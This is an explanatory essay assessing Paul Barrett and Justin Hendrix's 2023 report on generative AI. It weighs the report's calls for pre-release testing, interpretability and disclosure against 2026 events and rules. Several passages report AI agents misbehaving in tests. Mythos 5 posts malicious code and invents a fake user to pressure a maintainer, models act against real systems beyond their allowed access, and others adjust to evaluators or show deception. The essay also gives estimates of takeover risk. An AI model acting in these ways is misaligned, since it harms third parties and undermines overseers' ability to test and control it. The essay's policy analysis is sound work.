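# Paul M. Barrett's recommendations to AI companies and governments on generative AI

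## The 2023 report and its argument for regulating present harms first

*Safeguarding AI*, by Paul M. Barrett and Justin Hendrix, is a policy report on the dangers of generative AI, meaning AI systems that produce text, images, audio or code in response to a prompt. It came out in June 2023, seven months after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT, and makes four recommendations to AI companies and five to government. Its central claim is that companies and governments should first deal with the harm AI is doing now, because that is also the best way to prepare for anything worse.

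Barrett was then deputy director of the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, a research center at New York University's business school. He had spent more than three decades in journalism, mostly at The Wall Street Journal and Bloomberg Businessweek. According to the center's profile, *Paul M. Barrett*, his main subject there was the social media industry, and the report reflects this background. Hendrix taught and did research at NYU's engineering school and ran Tech Policy Press, a nonprofit publication on technology and democracy. The center works on human rights problems in business, from garment factories to online platforms, and described its approach as "pro-business, high standards" in a ten-year review (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2024). Craig Newmark Philanthropies and the Open Society Foundations funded its work on technology and democracy, including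 this report.

### Eight risks and nine recommendations

The first of the report's eight risks is that companies release models too early and keep too much about them secret. It comes first because it makes the other risks worse, since outsiders cannot judge a model they know nothing about. The other seven are disinformation, cyberattacks, fraud, privacy violations, bias and hate speech, "hallucination" (when a model invents false facts or sources), and the further decline of the news business.

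Barrett and Hendrix ask companies to:

1. Disclose where training data comes from and how they refine and test their models.
2. Do the main testing in the laboratory, before release.
3. Reveal when content is AI-made, for instance by watermarking, which puts a recognisable signal into it.
4. Work towards interpretability, the ability to explain from a model's inner workings why it gives the outputs it gives.

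They ask government to:

1. Enforce existing criminal, consumer protection, privacy and antitrust law against AI companies.
2. Strengthen the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, or create a new agency for digital industries.
3. Require more disclosure by law.
4. Pass a federal privacy law.
5. Pay for more computing capacity for AI research in government and universities.

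### The argument, step by step

Large language models (LLMs), the neural networks behind most chatbots, learn from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Barrett and Hendrix begin their argument by claiming that LLMs by themselves pose no threat to human survival, though they do not call superintelligent AI impossible. For the claim about LLMs, they rely on Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University.

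Newport (2023), in *What Kind of Mind does ChatGPT have?*, an essay for The New Yorker, reached that view by examining how the chatbot works. An LLM picks its next word by something like a weighted vote over the text it has learned from, adds the word to the prompt, and starts again. Training tunes the rules of the vote, which then stay fixed, so ChatGPT had no memory of past conversations and no model of its surroundings that it could update. Newport described a user who asked, in the style of the King James Bible, how to get a peanut-butter sandwich out of a video recorder. ChatGPT matched the style perfectly but advised prying the sandwich loose with a knife, which is no use for something jammed in a slot. Newport concluded that superintelligent AI might appear one day, but "it won't be in the form of a large language model".

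Barrett and Hendrix quote that conclusion but attach it to a different description of an LLM, as a kind of "rocket-fueled autocomplete". Newport based his conclusion on ChatGPT's frozen network and lack of memory, which were features of the product in early 2023 that engineers can change. He was also arguing largely about whether ChatGPT had a mind, but a program can break into a computer without being self-aware.

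The next claim, that generative AI already does harm, has better support, but only some of the evidence is of real events. Meta withdrew Galactica, a model for scientists, after three days because it made up papers and mathematical proofs, and a fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon went viral. Other evidence showed only what a model would do on request. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, asked OpenAI's GPT-4 for false stories 100 times and got one each time, which doesn't show whether anyone would have believed them. Several of the eight risks are forecasts, such as that fraud "will likely proliferate".

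Barrett and Hendrix base their argument for acting quickly on the history of social media. Platforms such as Facebook grew up in the 2000s with almost no federal rules. By late 2017, when Congress began to debate some, the companies had enough money and influence to resist, and five years of hearings produced no law to restrain them. On this argument, delay lets harm build up and also gives an industry time to grow strong enough to block regulation. This is plausible, but it rests on one case, in which delay was not the only obstacle. Barrett and Hendrix also mention partisan polarisation and note that the First Amendment bars the government from setting content policy for platforms. Congress would have faced the same constitutional limit if it had acted ten years earlier.

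Barrett and Hendrix then claim that regulating present harms is the best preparation for graver ones in the future. They give little argument for this, but one is easy to supply. An agency that has learned to examine chatbots for bias and fraud will have staff, legal powers and experience it can use against something more dangerous.

### The claim about LLMs in late 2026

Of these claims, the one about LLMs is now the most outdated. Barrett and Hendrix wrote in 2023 that LLMs had no actual means of resisting being turned off, and that an impulse to do so would be far more troubling in a future system able to act in the physical world. LLMs have since become the core of agents, programs that run code, open accounts and pursue a task over many steps. These agents do much more than complete text, though they don't quite act in the physical world.

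Field (2026) reported in *'Sock puppets'* that, in a test by the UK AI Security Institute, an agent running Anthropic's model Claude posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. When the project's human maintainer stood in its way, the agent invented a fake user to argue its case. The model's usual cyber safeguards were off, as Anthropic (October 2026) noted in "An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident", so this was not the behaviour of the product that customers use. Still, Newport's 2023 account would not have led a reader to expect it.

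Paul Christiano discussed the case in the annual Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 and concluded, more broadly, that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI, later headed AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, and recently joined OpenAI's board. By takeover he means, as quoted by Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, that AI systems with goals of their own are in charge on Earth, and that a person who wanted to stop them would be as helpless as one person against the US military. He put the risk for the coming year at about 10%, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. In a podcast interview with Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, he gave a one in three chance that, if nobody slows down, a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist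 within a year. The two figures are compatible, since an AI that could take over might not do it.

He is not alone. *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* (Newport, 2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, the head of alignment science at Anthropic, who puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10% and says his company does "not yet have a plan" for aligning superintelligence. Such estimates are judgements rather than measurements, but they come from people who work on the systems.

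In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Newport (2026) still holds that OpenAI and Anthropic cannot build superintelligence. He argues that scaling up LLMs will not be nearly enough and that the idea of AI programming ever better versions of itself is a trope from the 1960s. He expects "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk". He does not say which innovations are missing or return to the limits he listed in 2023. His position on policy has changed, however, and he now calls for outside intervention in the LLM companies because he thinks their belief in superintelligence makes them reckless.

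Experts now disagree about a claim that Barrett and Hendrix stated as fact in 2023. This disagreement weakens any case for regulation that depends on the claim.

### Whether the recommendations survive without it

Most of the report's recommendations do not depend on whether AI poses an existential risk. Barrett and Hendrix said that attention to nearer problems makes sense even for someone who fears that AI may one day endanger everyone. If LLMs can threaten human survival, the case for testing, interpretability and a public authority over model makers gets stronger. Watermarks and a privacy law would not prevent an AI takeover, but they would not hinder efforts to prevent one.

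The recommendations leave a gap because a rule about release takes effect when a product is about to reach the public, and the events Christiano fears happen earlier. *Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) summarizes a scenario in which a swarm of AI agents working inside a company gains control of it, copies itself out and spreads through the internet without anyone releasing it. Laboratory tests may also mislead. Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, reported Christiano's point that AI systems can detect a test and already adjust their behaviour to what the evaluator appears to want. Tests can also cause harm themselves. In Newport's account, OpenAI wanted a good score on a hacking test in the summer of 2026, so it removed restrictions from a large number of agents and contained them poorly, which led to an attack on Hugging Face,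 a company that hosts AI models.

Christiano wants the companies to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their research secrets and their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Otherwise, he argues, China could steal a superintelligence halfway through its development, and the companies would have to keep up their pace even if they saw their models going wrong. The nine recommendations include nothing like this pause. Barrett and Hendrix describe how the code of Meta's LLaMA appeared on the message board 4chan within days of its release to vetted researchers, but they treat the leak as a drawback of openness and never recommend better security.

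Barrett and Hendrix answered the general objection most directly in an opinion piece for The Hill, *We must address the AI risks right in front of us today*. They cited a poll in which 42% of chief executives at a Yale summit worried that AI could destroy humanity within five to ten years, and replied that the best way to start on such threats is to regulate the risks at hand. The reply is strong where present and future dangers have the same causes. Secrecy and designers who cannot explain their own models contribute to both, and they ask in the report why anyone should trust such designers to build something smarter. The reply is much weaker on timing. An agency that starts with chatbots needs years to learn how to regulate AI, so anyone who accepts even a fraction of Christiano's estimate has to want rules for development inside the companies at the same time. Rules for present harms look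 like useful preparation, but Barrett and Hendrix never showed that they are the best preparation.

Some critics go further than the report and treat talk of extinction as a diversion. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argues that the choice between apocalypse and redemption draws attention away from data centres and AI weapons while executives grow rich. The 2023 report makes a milder version of this argument when it remarks that "hyperbole distracts from the task at hand". Self-interest may well explain some of what chief executives say, but it explains less about Jacob Coxon, the Anthropic engineer who resigned in September 2026 and accused both his employer and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives".

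### Barrett's later work

Eight months after the report, Barrett and Hendrix changed which present harms they emphasized. In *Digital Risks to the 2024 Elections*, Barrett, Hendrix and Richard-Carvajal (2024) warned against fixating on generative AI. They found that the leading technological threat to that year's elections was the distribution of false, hateful and violent content through social media, ranking it above the use of AI to create such content. As evidence, they cited cuts at X, formerly Twitter, which had fired about 80% of its staff, and at Meta, which had reduced an elections team from more than 300 people to 60.

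Only one of that report's ten recommendations concerns generative AI. It calls for companies to label AI content, improve detection and set up a clearinghouse for identifying misleading material. The later report repeats four of the five requests to government from 2023 almost unchanged, omitting only the privacy law. It qualifies the earlier list of risks without retracting it. If disinformation is limited mainly by distribution, rules for model makers address the smaller part of the problem.

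Barrett has since left the center's staff and is an adjunct professor at the NYU School of Law. In July 2026 he reviewed a book by the journalist Josh Tyrangiel for the website Lawfare. In the review, *An Optimist's Account of Artificial Intelligence*, Barrett (2026) agrees with Tyrangiel that neither "doomers nor cheerleaders" deserve deference and that each application of AI needs its own scrutiny. He suspects that the size of general-purpose LLMs helps make them unpredictable, and suggests that schools might do better with models built for a narrow purpose. Barrett is applying the outlook of the 2023 report case by case. He does not discuss loss of control over AI in the review, which came out four months before Christiano's lectures.

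### Two instruments for comparison

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments to the White House on 21 July 2023, a month after the report. EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) summarises the eight pledges, which cover testing before release, sharing information about risks, cybersecurity, rewards for people who find flaws, watermarking, public reporting on what models can and cannot do, research into social harms, and the wider use of advanced AI. Breaking them carries no legal penalty, and EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, pointed out that the announcement included no way of holding the companies to account. The pledges about particular models cover only generative models more powerful overall than GPT-4 and any other model on the market at the time, so they do not apply to the products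 that Barrett and Hendrix were writing about.

The EU AI Act was still a draft when Barrett and Hendrix wrote their 2023 report, and they wanted US lawmakers to copy parts of it. The European Union adopted it in 2024 and is applying it in stages. The Act binds companies that put AI systems or models on the EU market, wherever they are based, and many organisations that use AI in their work. Most of it regulates AI systems according to their use. It bans a few uses, sets strict duties for "high-risk" ones such as hiring, and for some others requires little more than telling people that they are dealing with AI. A separate chapter covers general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks, such as the LLM behind a chatbot. Providers of these models have a basic set of duties, and more if a model poses systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harm that the most capable models could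 cause. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations.

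## Showing that a model is safe before release

Barrett and Hendrix's recommendation on release would change the industry more than anything else they ask of companies. They say a company should keep a generative AI system in the laboratory until it is "proven safe and effective" for its intended use. After release, the company should continue to monitor the system and be ready to take it off the market if significant unforeseen dangers appear.

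### Where the standard comes from

The wording comes from the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, non-binding principles that the White House published in October 2022. The Blueprint calls for testing and monitoring to show that systems are "safe and effective based on their intended use". Barrett and Hendrix leave out the rest of the sentence, which also calls for "mitigation of unsafe outcomes including those beyond the intended use". The omitted words matter for chatbots because people constantly use them in ways their makers didn't intend.

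Barrett and Hendrix also make the White House's rule stricter. In the sentence they quote, the White House wanted testing to include "the possibility of not deploying the system", which leaves the decision open. A firm condition appears only in the detailed guidance, under which a system with a known side effect that violates people's safety should stay out of use until someone can reduce the risk. Barrett and Hendrix apply a similar condition to every generative AI system, and the company has to meet it before release.

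They defend this with two comparisons. Drug companies do years of laboratory and clinical testing before they ask the Food and Drug Administration to certify a product as safe and effective, and nobody tests a new airplane design with passengers on board. The airplane comparison works well for consent, since test pilots accept the risk and passengers don't. The drug comparison is less simple because clinical trials are tests on people, usually a few dozen volunteers at first and thousands by the end. This is closer to a careful release in stages than to a laboratory test. "Safe" here also means only that the benefits outweigh the side effects for the named condition the regulator approves the drug to treat. Both points would make the rule easier to follow than its wording suggests, but Barrett and Hendrix discuss neither.

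Their release condition would slow deployment because companies would have to wait for test results, though a company that could test quickly could still release quickly. Their request that designers work on interpretability "rather than building ever-more-powerful LLMs" would also slow deployment. They don't propose a speed limit or a moratorium. In September 2026, two executives whom they criticise, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, went further and joined other industry leaders in calling for a slower pace of AI development, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

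### Bing and the case for testing in public

The main evidence in the 2023 report concerns Microsoft. On 2 February 2023 its president, Brad Smith, promised to identify and reduce harms "ahead of time". Five days later the company launched a version of its Bing search engine built on OpenAI's technology, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that "a race starts today". Microsoft had estimated that every percentage point of the search market it took from Google could bring in $2 billion a year in advertising. The new Bing generated replies to early users insisting that the year was 2022. It also generated claims that it had spied on Microsoft's developers through their webcams, which the company said had not happened, and messages to Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, declaring love for him and saying he should leave his wife.

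In March Microsoft closed its Ethics and Society team, whose job was to make sure that product designers applied the company's AI principles. The team had reportedly shrunk from 30 members in 2020 to seven. The newsletter Platformer obtained a recording of a staff meeting about earlier cuts, in which a vice president, John Montgomery, said the pressure from the top to get OpenAI's models to customers was "very, very high".

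The recording is good evidence of haste, but Bing is weaker evidence that more laboratory testing would have helped, because Microsoft says it did prepare. Natasha Crampton, its chief responsible AI officer, told Barrett and Hendrix that the company had drawn on all its resources for responsible AI. She said that Roose's experience was an extreme outlier which took very deliberate prompting, and that Microsoft stopped the behaviour within 24 hours. Any tester should have caught the wrong year, but behaviour that emerges in a long, odd conversation with a determined journalist is much easier to miss. Correcting it within a day is also what defenders of early release promise.

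AI companies use the term iterative deployment for releasing an imperfect model, watching how people use it, and correcting it as problems appear. Altman defended the practice before the Senate in May 2023, though he called OpenAI's technology "deeply imperfect" and favoured testing potentially dangerous models before release. Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president, said that "you can't build the perfect product in a lab". Amodei gave the best argument, which was that companies discover some abilities only after deploying a model to a million people. He recalled that the designers of one language model were surprised to learn, after its release, that it could write websites in JavaScript.

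Simple arithmetic supports him. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one conversation out of 100,000. Testers who run 10,000 conversations have about a 10% chance of seeing it, since 1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^10,000 is roughly 0.095. To be 95% confident that the fault is no more common than that, they would need about 300,000 conversations without an incident, and those conversations would have to resemble the ones real users will have. ChatGPT had 100 million regular users within two months. If each of them held one conversation, the fault would occur about 1,000 times, so discovering it after release would mean exposing real users to it.

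Testers also miss problems they don't think to test for. Before OpenAI released GPT-4, its testers found that the model would give advice on laundering money and obtaining an illegal gun, and the company retrained it to refuse. Barrett and Hendrix remark that these were only the questions the testers had thought to ask. They are criticizing OpenAI, but the point applies to any laboratory.

The problem is worse with agents, because they work for hours inside real networks. In *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, the Institute for Security and Technology points out that Anthropic ran a new 24-hour review of Mythos Preview before its staff could use it widely as an agent, but the most worrying behaviour appeared only afterwards, during monitored use inside the company. The institute still considers evaluation before deployment necessary, but it wants control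 to depend mainly on staged deployment, live monitoring and repeated authorisation.

Barrett and Hendrix reply that watching the market is vital but should be "a supplement to zealous in-house testing, never a replacement", and that using the public as guinea pigs is unacceptable. They also quote the rest of Amodei's remark, in which he worried that he might make a model very good at cyberattacks without knowing it. If a company needs a million users to discover such an ability, some of them will discover it before the company does. The reply is convincing for dangers that large, but it doesn't tell a company what to do about faults that no laboratory can find. And if "proven" is taken literally, no company could ever release anything. The obvious solution is to release a model in stages, first to a small group of users who know the risks, then to a larger one if the results are good. Anthropic's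 experience fits this approach well, since its own staff, not the public, were using the model when the trouble appeared.

Whether a company can safely learn from a model's use also depends on whether it can correct or withdraw the model. Microsoft could correct Bing in a day because Bing ran on its own computers. A company can't do this once it has published a model for anyone to download, and Barrett and Hendrix note that skilled users could strip the filters out of Stability AI's image generator. Monitoring and withdrawal offer little protection for such models, so their safety depends almost entirely on the tests before release. The rule should be strictest for these models, but Barrett and Hendrix state it in the same form for all models.

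### A model with no single intended use

The phrase "intended use" suits a tool with one job. The White House gave the example of a model that hundreds of hospitals used to predict sepsis. An independent study found that it performed worse than its designer had claimed and tired staff with false alarms. A chatbot has many uses. If its intended use covers everything a customer may lawfully ask, nobody can test it all. If the company defines the intended use, it can pass the test by promising very little. Google called its chatbot Bard "an experiment" and had it greet users with a warning that it wouldn't always be right.

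Medical advice shows the difficulty of judging whether a model is effective. Barrett and Hendrix cite a Harvard study from February 2023 that gave ChatGPT 48 written cases, ranging from mild viral illness to severe heart attack. Its diagnoses were right 88% of the time, against 96% for physicians and 54% for lay people. It did less well at judging how urgently a patient needed care. ChatGPT was a large improvement for someone who would otherwise have guessed, but not an effective replacement for a doctor.

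Barrett and Hendrix leave out two parts of the Blueprint that would help here. The White House wanted developers to compare a system with the way people do the task now, as a baseline, and to look for harm from deliberate misuse as well as normal use. This suggests dividing the burden of proof. The developer of a general-purpose model would test for harms that are serious whoever the user is, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks. A firm that turns the model into a medical adviser or a hiring tool would show that it works for that job. Barrett and Hendrix describe a hypothetical business that trains an LLM on the résumés of its past successful applicants and so teaches it to prefer white men. The LLM's developer could not have found that fault before release, because it comes from the business's own records.

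### Models that nobody can explain

The recommendation on interpretability contradicts itself. Barrett and Hendrix write that a risky technology "should not be unleashed on society" while its designers can't explain its behaviour. But they also accept that developers can test AI systems for flaws such as bias "even before they are entirely understood", and say developers should hold a model back if they can't reliably filter out harmful content.

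Taken literally, the first statement would have kept every LLM off the market in 2023, and still would today. Barrett and Hendrix quote Arvind Krishna, IBM's chief executive, as saying that anybody who calls a large AI model explainable "is not being completely truthful". The second statement is workable. Under it, release depends on how a model behaves in tests, and the company must also do interpretability research. This also fits the comparison with drugs, since regulators have approved medicines such as lithium without knowing exactly how they work.

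Interpretability has advanced since then, but not far enough to make the strict reading workable. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers at Anthropic traced some of the steps inside one of the company's models and showed, for instance, that it picks rhyming words before writing the line that leads up to them. Their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

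A year and a half later, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) investigated the GitHub attack by Mythos 5, a version of Anthropic's Claude. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, they repeated the situation in simulations, studied the model's written reasoning, and asked it questions. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on unsound grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results.

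A model's written reasoning is therefore a poor substitute for an explanation from its inner workings. The finding also exposes a weakness in the workable reading. If nobody can look inside the model, evaluators have to rely entirely on behavioural tests, despite Christiano's warning that models adjust to them. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model has reasoned that the scenario is not real. Good behaviour under the same belief deserves less trust.

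### A shelved model and dangerous tests

In September 2026 OpenAI did what Barrett and Hendrix had asked for when it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026). Researchers raised the concerns during internal testing (CNA, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026). OpenAI had earlier delayed GPT-6 Astra to add safety tests of the model's hacking abilities, and then released it (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026).

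A company in a fierce race can therefore test for something as hard to pin down as deception and give up a launch over the result. This is strong evidence that the rule is practicable, but not that companies will follow it voluntarily. OpenAI chose the tests, set the passing standard and judged the outcome, and it confirmed the decision only after The Wall Street Journal had reported it. Companies also disagree about when caution is necessary. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some of its work on models in August, days after Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were solid enough that it did not need to slow down.

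The GitHub attack happened during a test, so more testing before release would not have prevented it. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a hacking exercise on a simulated network, which the institute ran 122 times with seven models. In 10 of the runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations on the live internet. Nine of those 10 were among the 43 runs with Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI had switched off the safeguards. It had also deliberately left internet access open to see the most the models could do. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to treat the task as impossible within the rules. The behaviour began on 25 July, and AISI's general security monitoring detected it on 28 July.

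AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. It also concedes that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, because alert people intervened, such as the programmer who refused the malicious code, and not because of any technical barrier.

Other tests did breach real systems. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI did not know about the attack on Hugging Face for a week, and afterwards paused the training of new models for two weeks. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic did not discover one case from January 2026 until August.

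Barrett and Hendrix treat laboratory testing as safe and release to the market as dangerous. That was reasonable for a chatbot in 2023. For an agent, the most informative test is a realistic one with the safeguards off, which is also the riskiest. A demand for more testing before release therefore needs a second rule on how to contain the tests, which the 2023 report lacks. AISI is now adding tighter network controls and monitoring that can block an agent during a test. OpenAI has moved its own check earlier, so a model must pass an alignment evaluation before the company's staff can use it.

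### What the White House pledges and the EU rules require

In the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the seven companies promised internal and external red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model behave badly, for all major public releases of models within scope. They agreed to give particular attention to biological, chemical and radiological risks, hacking, the control of physical systems, a model's capacity to copy itself, and bias. They also promised to advance interpretability research. According to the introduction, companies have a duty to make sure their products are safe before releasing them to the public, but none of the eight pledges specifies what a company should do if red-teaming finds serious problems.

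Ee and O'Brien noticed this gap at the time in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*. The companies did not say whether senior managers must see the results before deciding on a release, or whether outside experts may test the final version of a model, not just an earlier one. A company could therefore find a serious danger, release the model anyway and still keep its pledge on testing.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act is binding and requires more. Providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk must evaluate them using state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, and must assess and reduce systemic risks that arise from a model's development, sale or use. A recital adds that providers should evaluate a model particularly before it first goes on the market. But the article doesn't set a level of risk above which a provider must withhold a model.

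The Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025 to help providers comply with the AI Act, contains a release condition. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter define in advance how much systemic risk they will accept. They then compare the model with those criteria, allow a safety margin, and go ahead with development, release or use only if they judge the risk acceptable. This comes closest to what Barrett and Hendrix wanted, and it also covers dangers that arise during development, before release. It is weaker in that each company writes its own criteria, and a provider that doesn't sign may show compliance with Article 55 in some other way.

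The code also covers different harms, requiring every signatory to assess four risks: loss of control over AI, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Signatories must look for other large-scale risks too, but a chatbot that invents legal cases or gives poor medical advice would hardly count as one. The Act deals with some of these ordinary failures through its rules on high-risk uses. For example, the provider of a hiring tool must check it against the Act's requirements before putting it on the market. Those rules are based on the tool's "intended purpose", so the EU has kept the idea behind the 2023 standard for products with a specific use, and applies a test of acceptable risk to the models they are built on.

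## Disclosing how models are made and labelling what they produce

Outsiders can't judge a company's tests without knowing what it trained the model on and how it ran the tests. Barrett and Hendrix therefore ask companies to disclose more so that researchers and regulators can assess their models, and ask Congress to require it. Their other transparency request is for labels that help people, such as voters watching a video, recognise AI-made content.

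### What to disclose, and to whom

Barrett and Hendrix want companies to reveal:

- where their training data comes from and what the datasets contain
- whether the data includes copyrighted material they ought to pay for
- what they do to reduce bias and privacy violations
- how they filter out harmful material, such as child sexual abuse images, and restrain answers about bombs or cyberattacks
- which tests they run for hallucination and harmful content
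- what progress they are making on interpretability

Lawmakers and the public would see some of this information. Vetted outside researchers would see the more sensitive part and publish studies that leave out personal data and trade secrets. Barrett and Hendrix don't say which items each group would see. Most of the list could be public, but a precise account of how a model learned to refuse questions about bombs would help anyone trying to get around the refusal.

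Their case for opening up the training data comes from Ben Schmidt, a vice president at Nomic, which makes tools for exploring large datasets. He argued that the data carries historic biases, and that people need to know which ones a model has absorbed to decide where it is unsuitable. Testing can find some of these biases, but testers know where to look if they know what is in the data.

### Between GPT-4 and LLaMA

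OpenAI's March 2023 technical paper on GPT-4 is their example of secrecy. Citing competition and safety, OpenAI withheld the model's size, hardware, training data and training method. The company had promised in 2015 to "freely collaborate" with others, a policy that its co-founder Ilya Sutskever later called simply wrong. The paper described some of GPT-4's faults, including its hallucinations, but did not explain what caused them.

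Meta's LLaMA, which leaked within days, is the opposite example. Barrett and Hendrix seek a middle ground in which companies explain their data, precautions and tests but keep their core code private. They also support Stanford researchers' proposal for an industry review board to develop shared norms for releasing models and giving researchers access.

LLaMA is an awkward example, however, because Meta had vetted the people who could download it, so the leak happened under an arrangement much like the one Barrett and Hendrix recommend. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can pass on a working copy. Vetted access is a reasonable answer to the leak if researchers instead search the training data on the company's own computers and take away only their findings, but Barrett and Hendrix don't specify this.

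Companies object that disclosure would reveal trade secrets to rivals and give criminals useful information. The middle ground answers both objections fairly well for tests and for measures against bias. It is less convincing for data, because the choice and mixture of data helps make one model better than another, so a full list of sources would interest any competitor.

Companies also have a legal reason to keep their training data secret, which the compromise doesn't address. A developer that lists copyrighted books among its sources risks a lawsuit from their authors. Anthropic settled one copyright case for $1.5 billion, as Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) mention in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, an annual scoring of what AI companies disclose. A promise to keep information from rivals won't persuade a company to publish evidence against itself, which is a good reason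 to require disclosure by law.

### How a legal mandate would work

For legislation, Barrett and Hendrix point to two social media bills from 2022. Under the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, a bipartisan Senate bill, the National Science Foundation would have reviewed research proposals, and platforms would have had to give data to the researchers it approved. The Digital Services Oversight and Safety Act, from House Democrats, would have set up an office in the FTC to certify researchers and required large platforms to assess their own risks and submit to audits. Neither bill passed.

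If such a law applied to AI, a researcher might propose to study how a model's training data portrays an ethnic minority. A public body would check the researcher and the project, the company would have to open the relevant data under agreed safeguards, and the researcher would publish the results. The main advantage over voluntary access, whichever agency enforces the law, is that the company couldn't keep critics out by choosing its own examiners.

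### How much companies disclose

Wan and colleagues score each company on 100 indicators, awarding a point for each it satisfies. Thirty-four concern what goes into a model, such as data and computing power, 30 concern the model and its release, and 36 concern its use and effects. To satisfy one indicator, for example, a company must disclose its five largest sources of licensed data. Two researchers score every indicator separately, and the company can then contest the result.

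In the latest edition, published in December 2025, 13 companies averaged about 41 points, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, xAI and Midjourney share nothing about their data, their models' risks or their measures against those risks.

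The drop from 58 exaggerates the decline, because 55 of the indicators were new, only nine were unchanged, and the researchers had made several stricter. But some of the decline is real. AI21 Labs, for example, published its computing and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. The share of companies approached that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% to 30% in a year, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

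Companies usually publish some results of their tests, but often without enough detail for others to repeat them. None adequately discloses how far its training data overlaps with the test questions, so outsiders can't tell whether a high score reflects ability or memorization. Disclosure about data is much worse. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each earned at most three of the 34 points for what goes into a model, so the complaint that Barrett and Hendrix made about GPT-4 still holds.

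IBM's score shows that a company can disclose almost everything and stay in business. It is weaker evidence that companies competing to build the most capable chatbot could do the same, because IBM sells mainly to other businesses, and such companies score far higher than the rest.

The index also shows that a company can let anyone download its models and still disclose little about them. IBM, AI21 Labs, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba all offer downloadable models, but the first two averaged 81 points and the other three averaged 30. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none came with a full account of how its training data was put together. Anyone can run and test these models, but doing so doesn't reveal what data they were trained on.

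### What pledges and laws require companies to publish

In the White House pledges, the companies promised a public report for every significant new model within scope. A summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies*, lists the contents as safety evaluations, important limitations, effects on fairness and bias, and results of adversarial testing. The list covers much of what Barrett and Hendrix wanted to know about tests but omits training data, the subject on which companies were most secretive. Morar and Trivedi (2023), in *How Tech Companies Can Make Recent AI Commitments Count*, criticised the pledges because they set no deadlines for the reports and did not provide for independent audits.

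California has gone further with two laws that took effect on 1 January 2026. One requires generative AI developers to post a summary of their training data on their websites. In it, they must name the data's sources or owners and state whether they bought or licensed the data and whether it includes copyrighted material or personal information.

The state's frontier-model law covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers of such models whose annual revenue is above $500 million must publish their approach to catastrophic risks and, with each new model, a summary of their risk assessments. They may black out trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but must describe what kind of information they removed and why. This is a practical answer to both of the companies' objections, since readers can at least see that something is missing.

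Article 53 of the EU AI Act comes closest to the division between public and sensitive information that Barrett and Hendrix had in mind. Providers of general-purpose AI models must:

- keep technical documentation, which the European Commission's AI Office can demand to see
- give information to firms that build products on the model
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content they used for training

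These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and providers of older models have until 2 August 2027. In the summary, a provider names its large public datasets and the websites that supplied most of its scraped text, but may describe privately licensed data in general terms. A newspaper can therefore find out whether a company scraped a lot of material from its site, but not which articles. Providers of open-source models are exempt from some of the documentation but must still publish the summary.

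However, the sensitive part goes to the regulator, and outside researchers have no general right to see it. Some companies have also resisted the Code of Practice, though the Act still binds them. Euronews (2025) reported that Meta refused to sign and that xAI signed the chapter on safety and security but not those on transparency and copyright.

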